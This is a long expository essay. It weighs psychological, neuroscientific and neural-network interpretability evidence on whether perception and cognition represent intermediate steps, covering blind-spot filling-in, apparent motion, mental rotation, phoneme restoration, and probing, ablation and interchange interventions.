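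People conclude that each display contains one continuous ellipse. But when a sudden change in the size of the grey shapes drew attention to them, attention spread to the region between them only if that region had the illusory tint. A second experiment found that attention spread to the tinted region even when people were trying to prevent it.

The two displays are so similar that comparing them separates the conclusion that the ellipse continues from whatever the brain adds when the middle looks grey. Davis and Driver attributed the difference in attention to the illusory colour. But the displays also differ in whether the middle of the ellipse looks hidden or exposed, and attention might depend on that. A label marking the region as grey and in front could also attract attention just as well as a point-by-point representation would. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the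 weak kind of filling in than for the strong kind.

### The blind spot is still unsettled

The dispute between Dennett and his critics began with the blind spot, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Murakami (1995) used the motion aftereffect, in which still dots seem to drift after a person has watched movement in the opposite direction. People used one eye to watch a moving pattern, which was placed so that the motion seemed to continue through that eye's blind spot. Murakami then showed still dots in the same part of the visual field to the other eye, which has receptors for that area, and the dots seemed to move.

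Neither eye had received any motion from that location. Pessoa and colleagues took the result as evidence that real and filled-in motion share an early pathway in the brain. They considered this a strong challenge to Dennett's idea that the brain ignores the blind spot. They added that the brain need not have represented the motion in a map-like way.

Cumming and Friend had obtained the opposite result in 1980 with the tilt aftereffect. People saw a striped pattern continue across the blind spot, but the part they seemed to see there did not measurably increase the aftereffect. Pessoa and colleagues pointed out that the brain might complete the stripes at a later stage than the one that produces the aftereffect. That is possible, but illusory lines elsewhere in the visual field do produce a tilt aftereffect, so the earlier stage can respond to at least some completed lines.

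Durgin questioned the positive result as well. He and Cole had studied an aftereffect in which a texture looks sparser after a person has stared at a denser one. A texture that people saw as continuing across the blind spot had much the same effect as a complete texture elsewhere in peripheral vision, but a different one from a doughnut of texture with a visible hole. This suggests that the brain filled in the blind spot, but the doughnut's hole also weakened the aftereffect in the textured part around it. A visible hole therefore seems to inhibit the response to its surroundings, and the blind spot may have matched the complete texture only because it causes no such inhibition. The cells involved may respond to such large areas that texture around the blind spot is enough to adapt them.

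Durgin and Cole also showed the two eyes conflicting images, so that people stopped seeing the texture in the blind spot. The aftereffect was about as strong as before, so it did not depend on people seeing the texture, which makes it harder to infer one from the other. The brain may still have filled in the texture, because real patterns can also cause aftereffects while a conflicting image hides them. Durgin's experiments studied texture, not motion, so they offer an alternative explanation of Murakami's result but do not test it.

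Dennett's idea that the brain might close the gap by drawing its edges together looks unlikely. Tripathy and colleagues had people compare the length of a bar that crossed the blind spot with that of a bar shown to the other eye. If the brain had closed the gap, the first bar should have looked shorter by the width of the blind spot, so a 10-degree bar that crossed 6 degrees of blind spot would have looked about 4 degrees long. People misjudged the length only slightly or not at all.

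Fiorani and colleagues came closer to observing filling-in directly. They found that some cells in the part of monkey V1 corresponding to one eye's blind spot responded when a bar extended across the blind spot. But the monkeys were under anaesthesia, and Durgin noted that the same kinds of cells responded to bars that continued behind another object, where people see no line. Pessoa and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet say whether the brain ignores the blind spot or actively fills it in.

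The answer may also vary between people who give similar reports. Walker and Mattingley reviewed cases of people with brain damage who reported seeing whole shapes when part of the shape was missing or fell where they could not see. In people who had lost part of their visual field, the evidence was consistent with the brain filling in the missing part. In people with neglect, who are unaware of things on one side of space, it was consistent with their not noticing that anything was missing.

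### The objection from speed

In *No Bridge Over the Stream of Consciousness* (1998), Dennett conceded that Pessoa and colleagues had corrected errors he had made because he didn't know about earlier research. He was glad they had noted that he had at least pointed to the kinds of experiments that could prove him wrong, some of which had already been done. He now accepted that various kinds of filling in do seem to occur in the brain, but he denied that the brain needs them for a scene to look complete.

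He also raised the new objection that artificial blind patches take seconds to fill in, while in normal vision the eye seldom stays still for more than about 200 milliseconds. An effect that takes longer to develop cannot be part of normal vision, so it cannot explain why ordinary scenes look complete.

The objection applies to Piantanida's and Nerger's experiments, where the borders also take seconds to fade, but not to the spread of brightness that Paradiso and Nakayama measured. Even at the lower estimate of its speed, that signal could travel 22 degrees in 200 milliseconds, more than enough to cross most objects in view.

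De Weerd's commentary offers an answer for the slower cases. In 1995, he and his colleagues had recorded from cells in V2 and V3 of monkeys looking at a texture with a grey hole in it. The cells' activity climbed over several seconds, at about the time people looking at the same display reported that the hole had filled with texture. Both the reports and the rise in activity took longer with larger holes. De Weerd thought that most of this time went into weakening the boundary between the hole and the texture, and that the texture spread quickly once the boundary had faded. Brightness could spread at once in Paradiso and Nakayama's discs because it did not have to cross a boundary.

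On this account, the long wait occurs only in the laboratory, but the fast process that follows may be part of normal vision. De Weerd had evidence for the slow fading from experiments with people, but he had not yet tracked the fast spread in the brain. He recommended comparing what a monkey perceives on each trial with rapid changes in its cells. In unpublished work, he had found no climbing activity in monkeys under anaesthetic, which fits the idea that this activity is related to perception, though those monkeys were a different species.

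The evidence on texture is therefore mixed. Cells do seem to signal texture in the hole, which they would not do if the brain simply ignored the hole, but it is less clear whether the texture spreads from point to point. Watanabe and Cavanagh studied another texture illusion, and Pessoa and colleagues guessed that in that case the brain only registers that there is more of the same, as Dennett had proposed.

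### The path between two flashes

Dennett's other main example was colour phi. Since 1998 researchers have mostly studied a simpler form of apparent motion, in which an object of one colour seems to jump back and forth between two places.

Yantis and Nakama (1998), in *Visual interactions in the path of apparent motion*, found that people were worse at detecting and identifying a simple shape if it appeared on the path of the illusory motion, even though nothing else was on the screen there. They suggested that higher areas of the visual cortex send back signals that activate a representation of the moving object in lower areas, and that this disrupts the representation of the real shape. Attneave and Block (1974) had reported no such interference, so the effect does not appear under all conditions.

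This is close to what Dennett asked for. If the brain represented only the conclusion that an object moved from left to right, there would be no obvious reason for a shape halfway along to be hard to see. But Van Humbeeck, Putzeys and Wagemans (2016), in *Apparent Motion Suppresses Responses in Early Visual Cortex*, point out that the brain may predict when and where an object will pass, and reduce its response to anything that fits the prediction. Interference would then be evidence of weaker activity in V1, not of extra activity representing the moving object.

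The two explanations differ on what happens in V1, but both require the brain to represent the object at places between the flashes. A prediction covering only the two ends of the path could not suppress a shape in the middle.

In *Primary Visual Cortex Activity along the Apparent-Motion Trace Reflects Illusory Perception* (2005), Muckli, Kohler and colleagues looked for the activity directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Two white squares about 16 degrees apart alternated on the screen. The researchers had already mapped which patches of V1 responded to the position of each square and to the space between them. In four of five people, they found patches that responded during apparent motion but not when a stimulus appeared at either end alone.

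They then tried to rule out other causes. When both squares flashed at the same time, nobody saw motion, and V1 responded less in the places corresponding to the path. The difference shrank but persisted when people had to spot digits in a rapid stream of characters at the centre of the screen, so attention to the path is unlikely to explain it.

In another experiment, four squares at the corners of a rectangle flashed in diagonal pairs. This display, called a motion quartet, can look like vertical or horizontal motion, and people switch between seeing one and the other while the display stays the same. In all six people tested, patches of V1 on the vertical path became more active when the person saw vertical motion.

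Some studies have found no sign of filling-in. Liu and colleagues used two concentric rings instead of squares and found no activity on the path in early visual areas. Poncet and Ales (2020), in *Neural responses to apparent motion can be predicted by responses to non-moving stimuli*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp. For motion over long distances, they found no sign that the responses to the separate stimuli interacted in space or time. Scalp recordings combine activity from large parts of the brain, so they could miss a weak response in a small patch of V1.

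Even a clear response on the path could mean only that something had passed by. Chong, Familiar and Shim (2016), in *Reconstructing Representations of Dynamic Visual Objects in Early Visual Cortex*, looked for more specific content. They showed people a striped pattern in one place and then in another at a different angle, so that it seemed to rotate as it moved. They could reconstruct an intermediate angle, which had never been on the screen, from activity in the part of V1 that corresponded to the path. They could not when both patterns appeared together or when people only imagined the motion.

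That is good evidence that the brain represents more than the two ends and the fact of motion. It does not establish the full series of frames that Dennett doubted, because one intermediate angle is far from a continuous series, and the fMRI signal builds up over seconds while each jump takes a fraction of a second. Chong and colleagues also used a form of decoding, which shows that V1 carried the information but not that any later process used it. The interference with real shapes on the path, found in different experiments, suggests that some later process does use it.

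### Whether the path is a step towards the motion

Dennett and Kinsbourne had warned that an intermediate state could be an effect of an experience and not its basis. Most of the evidence on apparent motion fits that description. Each cell in V1 responds to a part of the visual field too small to connect flashes 16 degrees apart. Cells in hMT+, a human motion area later in visual processing, respond to much larger parts. Muckli and colleagues therefore thought the activity on the path most likely came from higher areas such as hMT+.

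Later work supports them. *Non-stimulated regions in early visual cortex encode the contents of conscious visual perception* cites an analysis by Sterzer, Haynes and Rees that linked activity on the path to stronger feedback from hMT+ to early visual areas. It also cites a study by Vetter, Grosbras and Muckli that used magnetic pulses to show that hMT+ helps cause the perception of apparent motion. In *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, Karapanagiotidis, Morland and colleagues (2026) review further evidence, including scans in which the layers of V1 showed a pattern typical of feedback. They describe a working model in which hMT+ determines which motion the person sees, and V1 receives feedback that may stabilise the result and add spatial detail.

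If that model is right, the brain passes Dennett's test for apparent motion, but it doesn't use the path it fills in to conclude that something moved. The path is like the 7 that the third adding machine stored only after displaying 12. It could still affect later results, such as whether a person notices a shape that appears on the path. To find out whether the experience of motion also depends on the path, an experimenter would have to disrupt only the brain activity that represents the path and see whether the motion looked different.

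Karapanagiotidis and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 11 people, using the motion quartet and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. A classifier applied to the recordings distinguished vertical from horizontal real motion with nearly perfect accuracy. For illusory motion, accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers trained on real motion did not work on illusory motion, or vice versa.

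This may mean that the brain represents real and illusory motion differently. But the illusory signal was so weak that the classifier could easily have missed a shared part, and high-field fMRI had previously shown columns of cells in hMT+ that responded similarly to both. The classifier also decoded the axis of motion, which is part of the conclusion, so its results provide little evidence about whether the brain represents the places in between.

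Timing also limits what these experiments can show about colour phi. Most of them repeat the flashes many times, so the brain can learn to expect the next one. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* describes a study in which Ekman and colleagues repeatedly showed people a dot moving quickly across a screen. Afterwards, a flash at the starting point alone triggered V1 activity along the rest of the path, in the same order as the original motion but faster, while a flash at the end point did not. A brain that expects the second flash can therefore start to represent the path before that flash arrives.

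However, people see colour phi on the first trial, so if the brain fills in the path on that trial, it must do so after the second flash. Several researchers have noted that a single pair of flashes might therefore cause no interference, because the shape on the path would be gone before the brain detected any motion.

Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, suggest a simpler way an intermediate state could arise. They built very small networks of simulated neurons whose activity changes over time. In one network, two stimuli produced a "ghost" response that fell between the two real responses in both place and time. The ghost arose because the first stimulus primed the network and some forward connections covered long distances. It did not need feedback from a higher area. They conclude that colour phi may be "nothing more than a feature of dynamical processing in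 the brain".

If colour phi works like this, the brain could produce an intermediate response without first concluding that a spot had moved. The response would also be a by-product of ordinary processing, so Dennett's argument that the brain should not waste effort on unseen detail would hardly count against it. The model shows that a simple circuit can produce such a response, but not that the human visual system does. The experiments with people measured positions, angles and directions, and none tested for the colour halfway along. Someone could adapt Chong and colleagues' method to do so, using colours instead of angles and a single pair of flashes on each trial.

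## Do people go through the middle of a mental rotation, or really hear a restored sound?

People report steps when they think as well as when they look. Many say they compare shapes by imagining one of them turning through the angles in between. Dennett wrote in a note to his 1992 paper that these reports showed how the process seemed to people, and that it took later experiments on the timing of the imagined turn to provide "(partial) confirmation" that they were doing what they seemed to be doing.

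### Turning a shape in the mind

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler (1971), in *Mental rotation of three dimensional objects*, showed people pairs of drawings of objects made of cubes. Each pair showed either one object from two angles or an object and its mirror image, and people had to say which. When the objects were the same, response times rose linearly with the angle between the two views, by about a second for every 60 degrees.

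With T for the response time and d for the angle, the line is

T = a + bd,

where a is the time for everything that does not depend on the angle, and b is the extra time per degree. On such a line, the extra time for 120 degrees is twice the extra time for 60, as it would be if people went through 60 degrees on the way to 120.

Lynn Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, considered this only indirect evidence that people represent the angle in between. Other processes could produce the same line. People might compare the drawings feature by feature and need more comparisons when the angle is larger, without ever representing the object at an angle between the two. Similarly, a table machine with a timer could take longer over larger sums without doing any addition.

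### A test shape at the expected angle

If an imagined shape passes through 90 degrees, there should be a moment when the person is especially quick to recognise the real shape at 90 degrees. To find that moment, Cooper had to know how fast each person turned each shape, so she chose six people from her earlier experiments and calculated their speeds from their old response times. On average they took 1.74 milliseconds per degree, so an imagined shape would reach 90 degrees after about 157 milliseconds and 150 degrees after about 261.

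On each trial, the person saw an irregular shape for two seconds and then an empty circle, where they had to imagine the shape turning clockwise. After a delay, a test shape appeared in the circle. The person pressed one button if it was the original shape and another if it was its mirror image. On 144 of each person's 252 trials, the test shape appeared at the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then. On the other 108, it was 60, 120 or 180 degrees away from that angle.

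In the earlier experiments, these people had seen the shapes at only six angles, 60 degrees apart. On 36 of the trials with the expected angle, Cooper put the test shape halfway between two of those angles, without telling anyone beforehand.

When the test shape appeared at the expected angle, people answered in a little over half a second, no matter how far the imagined shape had turned. The average times for the 12 angles all fell within 32 milliseconds of each other. In the earlier experiments, the same people took about 313 milliseconds longer for a shape at 180 degrees than for one at its usual angle. When the test shape appeared at an unexpected angle, response times rose by 1.59 milliseconds for each degree between that angle and the expected one.

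Recognising the shapes by a feature that looks the same at every angle would explain why people's response times were constant at the expected angles, but not why they were slower at the unexpected ones. If people had jumped from one familiar angle to the next, they should have been slower at the angles in between, but on average they were not. Cooper concluded that any jumps were no larger than 30 degrees. She could not tell whether the imagined turn was continuous or consisted of small steps.

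The unexpected angles also show that the judgement depended on the intermediate state. People's response times depended on how far the test shape was from the angle the imagined shape should have reached by then. If they had compared the test shape with the original picture instead, their times would have depended on its distance from the original angle.

Six practised people are a small sample, but the response times of all six rose in a nearly straight line at unexpected angles. Cooper concluded only that at each stage people were ready to recognise the shape at a particular angle. She did not claim that anything in the brain had turned or looked like the shape.

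### Pylyshyn's objection

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn objected, most fully in 1981, that experiments on imagery may measure what people know about the world. Someone told to imagine a turning object will try to recreate what a real one would look like, and everybody knows that real objects take longer to turn further. On this view, the response times reflect that knowledge rather than any property of a picture-like medium in the brain. The objection seems to fit Cooper's experiment better than Shepard and Metzler's, because she told people to imagine a rotation.

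People who know how objects turn could easily produce a delay by waiting before they answer. Their fast answers are harder to explain this way. To recognise a shape at 150 degrees as quickly as at its usual angle, they must have prepared for 150 degrees before the shape appeared. To fake the slower answers at unexpected angles, they would have had to notice how far the shape was from the expected angle and slow down by about 95 milliseconds for every 60 degrees.

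Even if Pylyshyn was right about the source of the timing, people would still have had to work out where the shape should be at each moment, so they would have represented the intermediate angles, perhaps as something like a description rather than a picture. His objection is mainly about the format of the representation, which Thompson distinguished from whether there is an intermediate step. Cooper's results are good evidence for the intermediate step but don't establish its format.

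### The sound behind a cough

In 1970, Richard Warren replaced the first s in a recording of the word "legislature" with a cough, and people reported hearing the s anyway. Dennett listed this effect, called phoneme restoration, among the cases that researchers describe as filling in. He quoted the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who held that listeners construct the missing sound as well as the meaning, and that the constructed sound is no different in quality from one they really heard. But listeners could also report an s because they recognised the word and concluded that it must have contained one.

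The same question comes up with ambiguous sounds. William Ganong found in 1980 that people tend to report hearing a sound halfway between g and k as a g before "-ift", which makes "gift", and as a k before "-iss", which makes "kiss". Knowing the word might change how they represent the sound, or only what they report. Psychologists have built computer models of both explanations. In the TRACE model, units that stand for words send activation back to units that stand for their sounds, which changes the representation of the sound. In Merge, a later model, the word units send nothing back to the sound units, and information from the two is combined only in separate units that determine the response.

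Elman and McClelland (1988), in *Cognitive Penetration of the Mechanisms of Perception*, explained why the usual measures could not show whether word knowledge feeds back into hearing or only affects people's guesses. In TRACE, a model with such feedback, support from a word adds to the evidence from the ear. This mostly makes the model favour one answer, as guessing would, rather than making it better at telling sounds apart. Timing could not separate the two explanations either. Robert Fox had found in 1982 that word knowledge made no difference when people had to respond within half a second, which suggested a late decision. But feedback also takes time to build up, especially if the ambiguous sound comes at the start of the word.

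### Christmas tapes and foolish capes

Elman and McClelland looked instead for an effect on the next sound. The tongue is farther forward in the mouth for an s than for a "sh", so a k right after an s tends to be made farther forward than usual and sounds slightly like a t. Listeners correct for this by being more likely to hear a sound halfway between t and k as a k after an s, and as a t after a "sh". Both sides in the dispute agree that this correction, called compensation for coarticulation, happens at a stage that processes sounds, before word knowledge is used.

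In one version of the experiment, people heard "Christmas" or "foolish" followed by one of seven sounds ranging from "tapes" to "capes". In one condition, both first words ended in the same sound, halfway between "s" and "sh". If word knowledge supplied an "s" at the end of "Christma–" while people were processing the sounds, they should correct for it and hear "capes" more often after "Christma–" than after "fooli–". The correction should not occur if word knowledge supplied the "s" only when people decided what to report.

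Listeners' responses shifted as predicted, and two other groups gave the same result with different words. The shift was about 9 percentage points. Elman and McClelland had first simulated the experiment in TRACE, so they knew which direction to expect. The simulation had also produced a weaker shift for restored sounds than for clear ones. People showed the same difference with all three sets of words, but it was statistically reliable for only one set.

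Listeners are very unlikely to have produced this result by giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, because nobody asked them about the first word. Even a listener who suspected it mattered would have needed to know that an s makes the next sound seem more like a k. The prediction was also specific. Many things could make people slower or less accurate after an odd sound, but few would make them more likely to answer k after one word and t after another when both words end in the same sound.

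The shift might also have come from the vowel before the ambiguous sound, which could have carried traces of the original s or "sh". Elman and McClelland played the vowels without the rest of the word and found no reliable effect, though they found a hint of one when they added the ambiguous sound. They then gave "foolish" and "ridiculous" an identical, ambiguous last syllable, and the shift persisted. Meaning could also have caused it, since "Spanish gates" might seem more natural than "Spanish dates". But when people read such pairs on a screen, with a letter halfway between d and g, the first word had no overall effect on their choices.

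Arthur Samuel used adaptation, as vision researchers had with illusory lines and colours. People who hear a clear d over and over become less likely to hear a d in ambiguous sounds. In 1997, Samuel repeatedly played words such as "armadillo" with noise in place of the d, and listeners then reported fewer d's when they heard sounds ranging from b to d. His test was closer to Warren's cough experiment than Elman and McClelland's was, because noise completely replaced the sound. In 2001, Samuel got similar results with words such as "abolish", replacing the final sound with a blend of s and "sh".

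Critics of feedback answered that the 1997 result could have arisen among representations of words. Later they suggested that Samuel had found feedback for learning, which gradually retunes how a listener sorts sounds, rather than feedback that changes a sound as the person hears it. Repeated exposure makes the learning explanation hard to rule out. Compensation for coarticulation is a better test here because it affects the very next sound.

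### Does the word have to supply the sound?

In 1998, Mark Pitt and James McQueen pointed out that the brain might restore the s at the end of "Christmas" without knowing the word, because in English generally an s is more likely than a "sh" after that last vowel. They found that such differences in likelihood could shift how listeners heard the next sound even when the first item was not a word. When they used words in which s and "sh" were equally likely, the shift disappeared.

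James Magnuson and colleagues responded in 2003 by testing words in which the statistics favoured the wrong sound. The shift still followed the word, by about 6 percentage points. Magnuson, McMurray and colleagues (2003) replied further to McQueen in *Lexical effects on compensation for coarticulation*, arguing that feedback explained all the relevant data with one mechanism, while McQueen's explanation needed several.

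McQueen, Jesse and Norris (2009), in *No lexical–prelexical feedback during speech perception*, traced Magnuson's result to 16 practice trials. The direction of the shift depended on whether people had practised with words or nonwords, and when they practised with both, there was no word-dependent shift. Yet knowing the word still changed which sound people said they had heard at its end. One would expect this pattern if listeners reached a conclusion about the sound without representing it at the earlier stage.

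These objections do not all count equally against a restored sound. If statistics or practice led the brain to treat an ambiguous sound as an s, and this changed how people heard the next sound, then the brain represented an s that was not clear in the sound itself. That would pass Dennett's test, but it would not show that the s came from knowledge of the word, which is what the psychologists disagree about.

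They also disagree about whether feedback would help. Dennis Norris and Anne Cutler argued in 2021 that it would strengthen noise as much as speech. Magnuson, Crinnion and colleagues (2024), in *Contra assertions, feedback improves word recognition*, replied that competing words in TRACE suppress each other. If somebody says "tell" in a noisy room, the unit for "tell" becomes slightly more active than those for "cat" and "load" and suppresses them. The suppressed units then send less support to their own sounds, so feedback strengthens the noise less than the speech. In simulations with noise, feedback raised the share of words that TRACE recognised correctly by about 5 to 20 percentage points.

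Norris and McQueen (2025), in *Why might there be lexical-prelexical feedback in speech recognition?*, replied that this improvement was possible only because TRACE does not make the best use of its input, and that changing other settings could speed it up just as much. Both sides are reasoning about what a sensible brain would do, as Dennett did with his Thrifty Producer Principle, so the question still needs experiments on listeners.

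### The replications

Luthra, Peraza-Santiago and colleagues (2021), in *Robust lexically-mediated compensation for coarticulation*, suspected that many experiments had failed because of their recordings. If word knowledge does not restore the first sound, or if even a clear version of that sound does not shift the next one, there is no effect to detect. They therefore tested restoration and compensation separately. Ten of 35 candidate first words produced restoration, and only 20 of 130 pairings with a second word produced compensation when the first word ended clearly.

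The final experiment used four first words, "isolate", "pocketful", "maniac" and "questionnaire", each with an ambiguous ending. The second word began with a sound ambiguous between s and "sh", as in "sign" and "shine". The tongue is farther forward for the t of "isolate" and the l of "pocketful" than for the last sounds of the other two words, so listeners should hear s less often after them. Forty people reported an s 38% of the time after "isolate" and "pocketful" and 45% of the time after "maniac" and "questionnaire". In another group of forty, the figures were 39% and 45%.

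Luthra and colleagues registered their plan in advance, and no participant heard a clear ending to the first words during the experiment, which makes a bias like the one from Magnuson's practice trials less likely. Sound statistics favoured the same answer as the word in three of the four cases, so this experiment alone does not rule them out as the explanation. But across all the studies Luthra and colleagues could find, the statistics predicted fewer than half of the 26 cases where the effect appeared.

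*Lexically mediated compensation for coarticulation still as elusive as a white christmash* (McQueen, Jesse and Mitterer, 2023) presented data suggesting that the recordings contained an acoustic confound, some other difference in sound between the first words that could have caused the shift. This objection is more serious than the one about statistics, because the brain would then not need to have restored anything. The checks on the recordings could not rule out a confound, because they showed only that "maniac" and "isolate" affected the next word differently. Either the last sounds of those words or an earlier difference between them could have caused that.

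Luthra, Crinnion and colleagues (2024) replied in *Do They Know It's Christmash?* that feedback was the simplest explanation of all the data. They also objected that nobody could test the suggestion that acoustics, statistics and other factors had somehow combined. That objection is fair for the combination, but an acoustic confound on its own can be tested, for example by using identical last syllables, as Elman and McClelland did.

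Brain recordings provide some independent support for feedback. Luthra and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Noe and Fischer-Baum played sounds between d and t at the start of items such as "date" and "tate". About a tenth of a second after an ambiguous sound, the brain's electrical response resembled its response to a clear d when only the d made a word. The researchers could reproduce this in TRACE but not in models without feedback. However, people heard only one such pair in each block of trials, so they may have learned to expect a d before the sound began. Norris and McQueen still hold that all the evidence for feedback during listening has other explanations, though they think feedback for learning probably exists.

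## How is the test run on a neural network?

A researcher can pause a neural network partway through a calculation, overwrite some of its activations, and let it finish. Psychologists can't change a single sound inside a listener's brain, so they have to change the recording and hope that nothing else changes with it. This is partly why they have argued for decades about whether listeners' brains restore the s at the end of "Christmas".

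*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls networks "completely closed and controlled systems". A researcher can record every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change one activation while leaving the others alone. It is harder to find out which activations, if any, represent the intermediate step.

The three main kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are decoding, ablation and interchange interventions. For each, researchers first choose a site, which is a set of activations that might represent the intermediate step, such as those at one layer and token position.

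### Decoding: is the information there?

To look for a + b at a site, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and records the activations there. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a + b from them. If the probe predicts accurately on new inputs, the site carries information about the sum.

But the probe may have done the adding itself. The row number in the table machine identifies a and b, so a flexible enough probe could learn to compute their sum from it. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe to predict arbitrary labels. If that probe learns them just as well, the first probe's success with a + b is poor evidence that the site represents the sum.

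A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network with three neurons. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, one neuron holds 3 + 4 = 7, another holds the total, 12, and the last holds 5. The output depends only on the neuron that holds 12. A probe can read the 7 perfectly, but overwriting it would not change the output.

The same researchers found this gap in BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes could detect the relation between two phrases at nearly all the sites tested, but interventions had the predicted effect at only a few.

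Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small network with six extra positions for working out its answer before giving it. The task was arithmetic that wraps around at 50, in which the intermediate step is s = x₁x₂ + 1 and the answer is sx₃ + 1. A probe could read s at all six positions. They then gave the network a wrong x₂ and restored the activations from a correct run, one position at a time. This corrected about 80% of the answers at the first position and about 70% at the second in some layers, but none at later positions, where the probe could still read s.

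*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it.

### Ablation: does the site matter?

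Ablation tests whether the answer depends on a site at all. The researcher removes or scrambles the activations there and measures how much worse the network does. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write the effect as

effect = P_clean(o) − P_patched(o),

where o is the correct answer, P_clean is the probability that the model gives it in a normal run, and P_patched is the probability after they replace one activation with a scrambled version.

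A large effect shows that the output depends on the site, but not what the site represents. Suppose the dials on both adding machines are at 2, 3 and 4, so both displays show 9. Setting the stepwise machine's register to zero changes its display to 4. Setting the table machine's row number to zero changes its display to 0, because row zero holds the sum of three zeros. Both displays are now wrong, although only the stepwise machine had represented 2 + 3.

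The result also depends on what the researcher replaces the missing state with. Setting the register to its average value of 9 would make the stepwise machine display 13 instead of 4. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the usual replacements as zero, an average, a value from another input, or an optimised value, and notes that researchers often don't state which they used. It recommends checking how much of the effect any other disturbance of the same size at the same place would cause.

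### Interchange: does the answer change in the predicted way?

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces the activations at a site with those from a run on a different input. The network receives a state that it produced itself, and the researcher can predict the answer that should follow. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the algorithm that the network might be using. For the adding machine, the step is S = a + b and the answer is S + c.
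2. Choose a site that might represent S.
3. Choose a base input and a source input with different values of S. The predicted answer should differ from the normal answers to both.
4. Run the network on the source input and record its state at the site.
5. Run it on the base input, but replace the state at the site with the recorded one and let the network finish.
6. Compare the answer with the prediction, and repeat with many other pairs.

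With 2, 3, 4 as the base input, the first sum is 5 and the network normally outputs 9. With 6, 1, 8 as the source input, the first sum is 7 and the output is 15. If the site holds a + b, copying its state from the source run into the base run should change the base output to 7 + 4 = 11.

| Display after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 9 | The answer did not depend on the site, or the network had already used it |
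| 15 | The site carries the total, or all three numbers |
| 11 | The site carries the first sum, or the two numbers that make it up |
| Anything else | The swap disrupted the calculation |

Let N(b) be the network's answer to the base input b, and let N_{L←s}(b) be its answer when the state at site L comes from the source input s. If t is the predicted answer, the effect of the swap is

effect = P(N_{L←s}(b) = t) − P(N(b) = t).

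For the stepwise machine, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The second term matters more for a language model, which assigns some probability to every possible answer even without a swap.

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) count a swap as a success only if the answer changes to the one they predicted, the target. Any other change might only mean that the swap disrupted the network. The sum of three digits can be any of 28 numbers, from 0 to 27, so a disrupted adding machine that showed one of the 27 wrong answers at random would hit the target only about 4% of the time.

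Suppose the maker of the table machine numbered its rows in random order. Moving the row number from the source run into the base run gives 15, because it brings the 8 along with the 6 and the 1. Moving only some of the row number's digits leads to an unrelated row. No state in the machine stands for the first sum, so no swap reliably gives 11.

### The catch: copying the inputs also works

Suppose the maker numbered the rows by their dial settings, so that the base input leads to row 234 and the source input to row 618. Copying the first two digits from the source run into the base run leads the machine to row 614, which contains 11. The table machine's output therefore changes to the target, although the machine never added 6 and 1.

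In any network, copying a site can produce the expected answer even if the site doesn't carry the sum, because the inputs have to be somewhere inside the network. If the site holds 6 and 1 separately, copying both into a run where the third number is 4 changes the problem to 6 + 1 + 4, and the answer is 11 however the network finds it. The researcher therefore has to show that the site carries the sum and no longer carries the two numbers separately.

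One way to run the test is to compare inputs that have the same first sum. 6 + 1 and 3 + 4 leave the stepwise machine's register in the same state, but in the table machine they set the first two digits of the row number to 61 and 34. Two random digits carry about 6.6 bits of information and their sum only about 4, so a site that holds just the sum has lost about 2.6 bits. Swapping the states for 6 + 1 and 3 + 4 would not distinguish the machines, because the answer would stay the same in both.

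In a real network, the states for 6 + 1 and 3 + 4 are rarely identical, and the difference between them may or may not affect the answer. So researchers also look for a part of the site that carries only one of the inputs. If swapping that part changed the answer for 2, 3, 4 from 9 to 13 (6 + 3 + 4), the site would still carry the 6.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports this check on two networks. One was a version of BERT that judged whether a sentence followed from another that differed by one word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. Swaps at one site had the predicted effect every time, as would be expected if the site recorded whether one word implied the other. But part of the site carried the identity of a single word,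 and swapping only that part had the predicted effect 97% to 98% of the time, which showed that the site held the two words rather than the relation between them.

The other network judged whether two pairs of objects were either both matched or both unmatched. One site in this network seemed to record whether the first pair matched. When the researchers searched that site for the identity of the first object, swaps had the predicted effect only about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. This suggests that the network represented the relation itself, though the search could have missed representations of the separate objects.

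### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction defines when an algorithm is an accurate simplified description of a network. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues developed it for neural networks from earlier work on causal models. The version below follows *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023).

Call the algorithm H, for high-level, and the network L, for low-level. The researcher first proposes an alignment between them, which has two parts:

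- For each variable X in the algorithm, the alignment selects a set of variables in the network, Π_X. These sets do not overlap. Any network variables left over have no counterpart in the algorithm.
- For each X, a function π_X translates states of Π_X into values of X. Every value of X must correspond to at least one state, but some states may have no translation.

Together, these functions make up a translation τ from complete states of the network to complete states of the algorithm. They also determine a translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

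τ(L_i) = H_{ω(i)}.

Here L_i is the state of the whole network after the intervention i, and H_{ω(i)} is the state of the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. For the stepwise machine, putting the register from 6, 1, 8 into the run on 2, 3, 4 gives a display of 11. Setting S to 7 in the algorithm while c is 4 also gives 11.

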